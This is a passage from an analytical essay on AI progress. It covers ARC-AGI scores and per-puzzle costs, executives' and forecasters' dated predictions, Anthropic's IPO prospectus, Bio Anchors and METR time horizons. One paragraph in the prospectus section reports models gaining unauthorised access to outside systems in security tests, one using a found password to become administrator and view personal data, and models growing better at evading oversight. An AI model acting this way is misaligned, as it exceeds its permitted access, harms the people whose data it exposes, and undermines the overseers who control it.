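An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. The same rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the test, wanted problems that people find easy but that a computer can't answer from memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a measure of how well a system generalises from a few examples to a new task. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, keeps some puzzles private so that nobody can prepare for them.

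Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles at a low-compute setting and 87.5% at a setting that used about 172 times as much compute. The post called this "a genuine breakthrough" and advised readers to revise their intuitions about AI. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* noted that o3 was the first model to pass the prize's 85% threshold, although it exceeded the cost limits to do so.

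OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score was due to it.

### One experiment, three prices

OpenAI wasn't selling o3 yet, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by counting the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and multiplying them by another model's list price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the low setting, or about $17 each, and no estimate for the high setting. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, and Data Phoenix reported a new estimate of around $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro. The table gives the estimates for the 100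 hidden puzzles. The token prices and the missing high-setting costs were calculated from ARC Prize's token counts.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | withheld (about $3,400 at this price) |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

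The experiment was the same each time. At the March price, even the low-setting run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the public leaderboard. One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use that price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880 at $80 per million. All these figures show what a customer would have paid if OpenAI had sold o3 at another model's price, not what OpenAI spent.

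### Paying for more attempts

The cost of an answer has three parts:

cost per puzzle = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

- Low setting: 6 × 55,800 × $0.00008 = about $26.80
- High setting: 1,024 × 55,700 × $0.00008 = about $4,560

At the high setting, o3 did not write more on each attempt. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six.

ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 searched for answers, but a simple voting scheme shows why more attempts can help. Suppose a model finds the right answer on 30% of its attempts, its wrong answers are all different, and it submits its most common answer. With six attempts, the right answer comes up at least twice, enough to win the vote, only 58% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it comes up about 300 times and easily wins. But if the model never finds the right answer, extra attempts only increase the cost. Even at the high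 setting, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles.

The extra attempts were poor value. The low-setting run solved about 76 puzzles for $2,680, or $35 each. The high-setting run solved about 12 more for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. People solved these puzzles for about $5 each.

A model also costs more to run when it reasons for longer on a single attempt. In one example from ARC Prize (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the company's Deep Think mode used 138,000. An outside company, Poetiq, added software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

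Readers can therefore learn little about how good a model is from a score without a price. After the o3 test, ARC Prize required every result to include its cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against costs and notes that the gains typically flatten as a model spends longer on each task.

### The model that customers got

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had demonstrated. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At high, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since earlier answers were more often correct.

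OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released version of o3 for chat, that customers could not get as much computing per question as the preview had used, and that it had not trained the released version directly on ARC-AGI. Anyone who bought o3 expecting the December score would have been disappointed. A visitor to Upside's factory might have felt the same on learning where the fillets came from. But the gap closed quickly, and by December 2025 OpenAI was selling a model that beat the preview's best score.

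### From $4,560 to two cents

That model was GPT-5.2 Pro. It scored 90.5% on the original test at $11.64 per puzzle, a gain that *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, set against the roughly $4,500 of a year earlier. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, scored 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle. The total fall is

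- December 2024 to December 2025: $4,560 / $11.64 = about 392-fold
- December 2025 to July 2026: $11.64 / $0.02 = 582-fold
- Both together: 392 × 582 = about 228,000-fold

A 228,000-fold fall over 588 days means the price halved about every 33 days. ARC Prize rounds to the nearest cent, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 180,000-fold to 300,000-fold.

Starting from the 1,024-attempt setting exaggerates the fall in price, as starting from the €250,000 burger did for cultured meat. Almost nobody would pay for 1,024 attempts when six do nearly as well. Measured from the low setting, the price still fell 1,340-fold, from $26.80 to $0.02, halving about every eight weeks, while the score rose by 13 points.

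DeepSeek might be selling below cost, as Eat Just did with its nuggets, but a December 2026 result that involved no seller's discount makes that a weak explanation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a freely available model offline on four small graphics chips for twelve hours. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored under 3%. ARC Prize says such contest entries are limited to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

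### The price of a token and the cost of a task

Prices have also fallen sharply on other tests, though by less. In 2025 Epoch AI took six tests and, for each, compared the price per token of models that reached the same score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all score levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

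A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a whole test and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, prices would have fallen 13- to 41-fold over the 588 days in which the ARC-AGI price fell at least 1,340-fold. A company that used the ARC-AGI decline to forecast the price of AI work in general would therefore be choosing an unusually favorable case.

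Token prices and task costs can move in opposite directions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI raised its price from $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1 to $14 for GPT-5.2, but argued that complex tasks should cost less because the new model needed fewer tokens. At those prices, a task gets cheaper only if it takes less than 71% as many output tokens as before. Such savings are possible. In an Epoch AI comparison described in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems, and eight months later GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

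Spending can rise when people give models harder work, even if the price per token falls. If that price falls to a tenth but a longer task takes 30 times as many tokens, the bill triples. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. The $2,400 a day of agent use by OpenAI's researchers is an example of this higher spending.

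The prices customers pay reflect both trends. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which tracked list prices from February 2024 to October 2026, estimates that the price of a fixed level of quality fell 71% a year, while the average price paid fell only 17%. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The savings come from new models, and many buyers choose a better model instead of a cheaper one. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, though prices within the cheapest class of models halved only every 1.1 years.

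### Why software got cheaper faster than meat

Cheaper computing explains little of this fall in price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that, each year, better hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the cost of a given score on science questions about 3.2-fold. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and comes from a small number of open models over a short period. With better hardware alone, an answer from o3 at its low setting would still have cost about $17.50 in July 2026.

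Most of the improvement came from models that need less computing per answer. Frieder's system uses some of the methods for achieving this. The model's 176 billion parameters would fill 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, far more than the system's four chips can hold. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored most of the rest at three bits per number, and trained the compressed version to imitate the original. A small second model guessed the next few tokens so that the large one only had to check them.

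A developer also pays for training only once. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. When a company publishes the file, as DeepSeek did, hosting firms can sell the same model and compete on price. The investment firm a16z observed this with earlier open models from Meta and Mistral.

Cultured-meat companies can copy a good cell line cheaply too, but the price of amino acids still sets a minimum cost per kilogram. Every AI answer uses chips and electricity, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum cost for its tokens. This is the best reason to expect AI prices to fall faster than cultured-meat prices.

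### A solved puzzle and a finished job

Some of the fall in price may be peculiar to ARC-AGI. ARC Prize suspects that companies' models are now too closely fitted to the test's format, whether or not anyone intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model referred to colours by the test's own numbering, which nobody had given it. Such a model may solve new grids cheaply but cost more to use on unfamiliar work.

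Frontier models are also still expensive to run on newer tests. ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, replaces grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September at a cost of $26,000. Three months later, Frieder's system scored 75.56% in nine hours on one graphics card, though on a different set of games.

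Scores on these games depend heavily on the software around the model, and an employer's set-up will differ from those tested here. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, surprised the company by doing badly on simple games. Its score tripled once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its notes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next and 70.3% with the standard set-up.

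A business that uses a model also has to find its mistakes. DeepSeek's model gets about 11 puzzles in 100 wrong, and ARC Prize knows which ones because it has the answers, which a business usually doesn't. If a person earning $30 an hour takes two minutes to check each answer, the check costs $1, fifty times the price of the answer, so making the answer free would save the business only two cents.

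## Dated predictions by AI company leaders and by outside forecasters

Anyone who scores the predictions AI company leaders make in interviews must first decide what would have counted as coming true, whereas ARC Prize can check a model's answers against an answer key.

The claims in the table come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. All the claims drew press attention, and every predicted date has passed or will pass by the end of 2027. Selecting well-known claims favours bold ones, since few people repeat an executive's forecast of modest progress, so the table can't be used to calculate a success rate to compare with the 11% for cultured meat. The table also leaves out OpenAI's AI research intern, which the company said it finished on time.

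| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Wrong, and at least eight months early even for Anthropic |
| Amodei, same interview | AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Had not happened, but "may" allowed for that |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met, still open |
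| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter" than people in under five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably "next year", within two years | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Wrong |
| Musk, January 2026 | The same, by the end of the year or in 2027 at the latest | End of 2026, or 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met, and far exceeded |

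### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Dario Amodei said in a public interview that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" in its article but omitted it from the photo caption, which reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

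Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the software industry's, he was far off. The analytics company DX put AI's share of merged code (code accepted into a team's shared codebase) at 22% in the last quarter of 2025. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts the share at 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, across more than 400 companies. That figure averages developers' own estimates, and DX treats it as the share of work developers hand to AI, not a count of lines.

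The prediction can be read more charitably as applying only to Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the interview, the AI safety group Redwood Research judged it false on that reading too. Redwood estimated that AI wrote around half of Anthropic's merged code and reached 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting throwaway scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of its code, Amodei replied that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

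Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, and that the 90% Anthropic's leaders had quoted included scripts and experimental code. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company's figure was 90% by November. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) put the share of Google's new code generated by AI at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn.

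A change that Amodei expected within six months took at least fourteen at his own company. That is a large error for such a short forecast, though cultured-meat founders missed by more. Redwood had guessed nine to fifteen months, which may also have been slightly too early. Redwood was more bothered that Amodei called the prediction true when it wasn't, since outsiders can't see the codebase and have to rely on the company to report its own misses.

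### Powerful AI, with three different hedges

Anthropic gave several versions of its larger forecast in March 2025. In a submission to the White House on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When it announced the submission on its website, the company wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. On 10 March, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take another two years, three, "maybe four", and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. A critic could therefore hold the company to an earlier date than a defender would. In the submission, Anthropic also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.

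Anthropic did at least turn Amodei's description of powerful AI into four conditions. The system must

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including audio, video, mouse and keyboard;
- reason through complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks", as a highly capable employee would;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

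AI now does top-level work in mathematics, but the evidence for biology and engineering is weaker. The condition on long tasks is loosely worded, so a system that works alone for hours arguably meets it. METR's 27-hour figure would be enough on a lenient reading, but a stricter reader could point to Epoch AI's finding in November that no model it tested met its standard for an employee. The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it requires a connection to a robot but doesn't require the robot to have a person's dexterity.

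Judgment is probably where current models fall furthest short of a Nobel-level colleague, who ought to do more than improve on people's mistakes. Anthropic tested judgment by asking various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice. A second model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

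If a system has to meet all four conditions reliably, none had done so by early December 2026, with a few months left. The forecast still looks much better than it did to most people when Anthropic made it. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". For a forecast of early 2027, a margin of two years either way runs from early 2025 to early 2029.

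### Musk's moving date

In July 2020, Elon Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024, he told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might arrive by the end of that year and would arrive no later than 2027.

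There is no agreed test for whether an AI is smarter than the smartest human, but the first two predicted dates were wrong on any ordinary reading. In November 2025 OpenAI still expected AI to make its first very small discoveries in the future. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

Musk's second and third statements were 21 months apart, and his outer limit became 20 months later, so the goal was about as far away as before. Cultured-meat forecasts followed the same pattern for a decade. Musk's record looks better over a longer period. Since 2020, his date has slipped by about two and a half years in five and a half, so the wait he predicts has shrunk from five years to two or less.

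### Very small discoveries and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI, by contrast, predicted too little. In November 2025 it put Altman's forecast about discoveries in writing, and expected "very small" ones in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but admitted that it could be wrong. By September 2026 its models had helped to solve decades-old mathematical problems, which was already more than "very small". In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

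OpenAI's forecast was right as a minimum but badly wrong as a description of 2026, and the significant discoveries arrived more than a year before the date it gave. The company may have been surprised, or it may have preferred a promise it was sure to keep. Its internal forecasts from that autumn would show which explanation is right.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and no clinical trial is needed. Capacity reported that OpenAI also expected discoveries in healthcare and education, but a proof about prime numbers is little evidence that AI will make them. In the same announcement, OpenAI predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant". Adding this was sensible, but the prediction is too vague to score.

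### Outside forecasters were usually too slow

Forecasters with no AI company to promote have mostly underestimated progress, as OpenAI did. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI tests by the following June. For MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%, they expected 12.7%. The result was 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as forecast. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) also reports that progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering was slower than expected.

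The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a larger group. In 2022 it asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, to forecast many kinds of risk and progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the questions whose outcomes were known by then. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters' median date for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

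In another study, around the start of 2025, the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most said after 2030, but tests that spring showed that OpenAI's o3 could already do it.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. In late 2025 the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is

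1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/15) = about 6% a year

and it happened in the first of those years or so. One early arrival doesn't prove a 6% forecast wrong, but it comes after several other surprises in the same direction.

Forecasters may be adjusting. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked about 400 people to predict the year's results. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were fairly close, but they were further off on revenue. By the end of the year, the leading AI companies were together earning revenue at nearly twice the rate the forecasters had expected.

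These studies weaken any argument that runs from missed cultured-meat dates to missed AI dates. Discounting AI forecasts in 2021 or 2022 because technology forecasts are usually too hopeful would have made the errors worse. But the studies provide narrow evidence. The same improvement in language models raised scores on all four benchmarks, so the results are not independent. Companies also work hard to do well on well-known tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness does. The studies don't vindicate the leaders either, because their best-known forecasts were about much broader abilities than passing an exam.

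### Capability is not output, profit or jobs

Predictions about AI in the economy have to get more things right than predictions about what a model can do. A model has to find a proof only once, but a tool for business has to work reliably in daily use, alongside people who have to check what it does.

The difference is clearest in software, because programmers took up AI early. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, used a classifier to find AI-written functions in 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. If people had written as much code as before and the AI's 29% had been added to it, output would have risen by about 41% (29 divided by 71). The study counts functions and contributions differently, so the comparison is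 rough, but most of the AI's code seems to have replaced code that people would have written.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason why. They followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools, comparing early adopters with late ones. Both coding assistants and autonomous agents made programmers more productive at coding, but neither the firms' software output nor their employment changed as much as that gain alone would imply. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Colleagues took longer to check each change, commented more and sent more work back. DX found that the median proposed change grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, which probably slowed review further.

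Anthropic describes the same bottleneck. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Amodei had allowed for something like this in the March 2025 interview, when he said that AI would make programmers more productive as long as some small pieces of the job still needed a person, and would eventually take over those pieces too. The first part of that prediction fits the 2026 evidence well.

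Amodei's best-known warning about jobs came in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, and because he said "could", almost any result would be consistent with the warning. Chen and Stratton's firms are a poor test of the warning because they cover only one occupation, but they do show that how people work can change a lot while employment changes much less.

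Revenue has been the exception to the lag. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is an operating profit of about $1.8 billion, although "adjusted" margins leave out some costs. The company also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, not from selling AI below cost. Eat Just, by contrast, lost money on every nugget, and no cultured-meat company has had sales near this scale.

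High revenue doesn't show that buyers are getting their money's worth. They may be experimenting, or afraid of falling behind. DX's *AI in engineering* reports that nearly all developers now use AI and say it saves them more time every quarter, but that the gains are not leading evenly to better outcomes.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons not to

AI leaders have the same motive to predict early dates as cultured-meat founders had, but far more money is at stake. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Its public share sale that November totaled about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. That is more than a thousand times what all cultured-meat companies together raised in 2025. Musk's xAI announced a $6 billion funding round seven weeks after he told Tangen that superhuman AI was probably a year away.

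Bold dates also help with recruiting. A researcher choosing between employers may prefer the one that expects to make history soon, particularly if it pays partly in shares. But staff also take the companies' warnings about AI seriously. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the industry in September 2026 over AI risk, and the company's head of alignment science agreed with him.

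In its White House submission, Anthropic said that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and used that date to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of AI models and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the company would make much the same requests if it simply believed its forecast.

Companies also have reasons to understate their progress. Talk of superhuman AI invites regulation and frightens customers, and an accurate account of unreleased models would help competitors. A modest target is also easy to beat in public, and OpenAI lost nothing by promising very small discoveries and then exceeding them.

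Spending is better evidence of what executives believe than their public statements. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about eleven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, and a company that privately expected progress to stall would be unlikely to sign them. Mills also reports that Anthropic had previously underestimated how much computing it would need. But a company with such commitments needs investors to stay optimistic, so its leaders have a stronger motive to sound confident after signing.

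### What a prospectus must say and an interview need not

Selling shares to the American public changes which claims a company can safely make. The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus and describes its finances, business and material risks. Investors who lose money can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in that filing without proving intent to deceive. To win a fraud case over an interview, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. American law also protects some forecasts by listed companies if they come with proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

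Companies become very careful about what they say as a result. When Anthropic first submitted a draft filing for a share sale in June 2026, it announced this under a rule that limits what a company may say at that point. Anthropic (2026) said little more than that it had filed without setting a price or number of shares, and that the sale would depend on market conditions.

The full prospectus appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code", which could mean 51% or 95%. Eight days later, Europa Press reported the company's figure of 90% and its view that drastically faster progress was close.

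The prospectus is more informative about bad news. Mills reports that it disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator and looked at someone's personal information. The prospectus also warned that models were getting better at evading oversight. Executives seldom volunteer such things in interviews. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

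Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor guide to candour, because a warning that something could happen protects the company if it does happen and does it little harm if it doesn't. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus written for the public.

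Readers disagree about whether the filing is alarming. Nolan compares it with other companies' filings and calls its warnings, which mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down quite a lot compared with what Anthropic's own people have said for years. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%, but the filing's warning that AI "could" pose such a risk would be just as accurate if he thought the chance was 1%.

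## Independent models of AI progress: Bio Anchors and METR's time horizons

In 2020, while Open Philanthropy was paying Humbird to model the costs of a cultured-meat plant, its own researcher Ajeya Cotra built the closest equivalent for AI. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra had no product to sell, and she published the model so that readers could change its inputs.

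### How Bio Anchors arrived at 2052

The model compares the computing that training would need with the computing a developer could buy:

affordable computing = dollars spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

An operation is a single arithmetic step. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the product on the right reaches the amount needed.

Nobody knew how much that was, so Cotra took estimates from biology. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then after a billion seconds, or 32 years, it has done 10²⁴. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have done 10⁴¹. Cotra gave these two estimates weights of only 5% and 10%. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates for training a neural network of roughly brain-like power. Those estimates differ mainly in how long it takes to find out whether the network did something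 well. If the answer comes after an hour instead of a second, each training example takes 3,600 times as much computing.

For the other inputs, Cotra forecast that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

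A simplified example shows how much the date depends on each assumption. Suppose a developer in 2025 can afford 10²⁷ operations but would need 10³⁴ using that year's algorithms. Assume also that spending grows without a ceiling and hardware improves, both at Cotra's rates.

| Computing needed | Algorithms halve it every | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 2.5 years | 2043 |
| 10³⁶ | 2.5 years | 2048 |
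| 10³⁴ | 16 months | 2039 |
| 10³⁴ | 7 months | 2034 |

Making the task a hundred times harder delays the date by only five years, because everything on the right of the formula grows exponentially. Speeding up the algorithms brings it forward by nine years. The biological estimates got most of the attention, but an error in a growth rate could matter just as much.

### One input that was far too slow

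Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the Bio Anchors forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). He called it "incredibly prescient" in many ways. It predicted the AI boom and expected more computing power to keep producing better models. In the discussion that followed, Alexander said that its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong, but that its other inputs were more or less correct.

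Later measurements support this. The estimate that computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year nearly matches Cotra's hardware assumption. The estimate for algorithms, a 3.2-fold gain each year, means the computing needed halves about every seven months. Even the low end of its wide margin of error, 1.5-fold a year, implies a halving about every 20 months, which is faster than Cotra assumed.

According to Alexander, only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra made the forecast. It found that the computing needed to match a well-known image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought general progress would be slower and rounded the rate down. Alexander argues that rounding up would still have given a date that was much too late, and the third row of the table supports this. Humbird overstated amino acid prices for a similar reason, as both modellers applied a little evidence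 from one market or task to another.

A commenter suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's date, and that if the algorithm estimate had been higher, she would have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable-sounding answer. Alexander considered this explanation but came to doubt it, because Cotra had no second study to choose from. The inputs did leave some room for choice, since in 2022 she moved her median to 2040, citing several changes to the model. Any such pressure would have run in the opposite direction from the pressure in cultured meat, because in 2020 a forecaster risked more ridicule for saying 2030 than for saying 2050.

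Nobody can yet score the 2052 median from Bio Anchors as wrong, because transformative AI has not clearly arrived and the model gave a range of dates. But the forecaster's independence and open spreadsheet didn't prevent an error that made one factor in the model grow several times too slowly.

### How METR times a task

Bio Anchors estimates AI ability from inputs, whereas METR, where Cotra now works, measures it directly. METR first pays people with relevant skills to do a task and records how long they take. AI models then try each task several times, and a program usually checks whether they succeeded. METR's first study used about 170 tasks, ranging from software jobs that take a few seconds to machine-learning research that takes a full day.

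For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task length in human working time, not how long the model runs. A model with a horizon of 27 hours might finish a 27-hour task in one hour, or fail at it in ten minutes.

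A success rate near the middle of the curve, such as 50%, is easier to estimate than one near the end, but few employers would accept a 50% success rate. In METR's first study, the length of task that a model completed 80% of the time was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.87. At that steepness, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about eight minutes.

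The human times are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful one. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the current estimate of 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62.

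Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

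### From fifty minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The chart became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes one forecasting group calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
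|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

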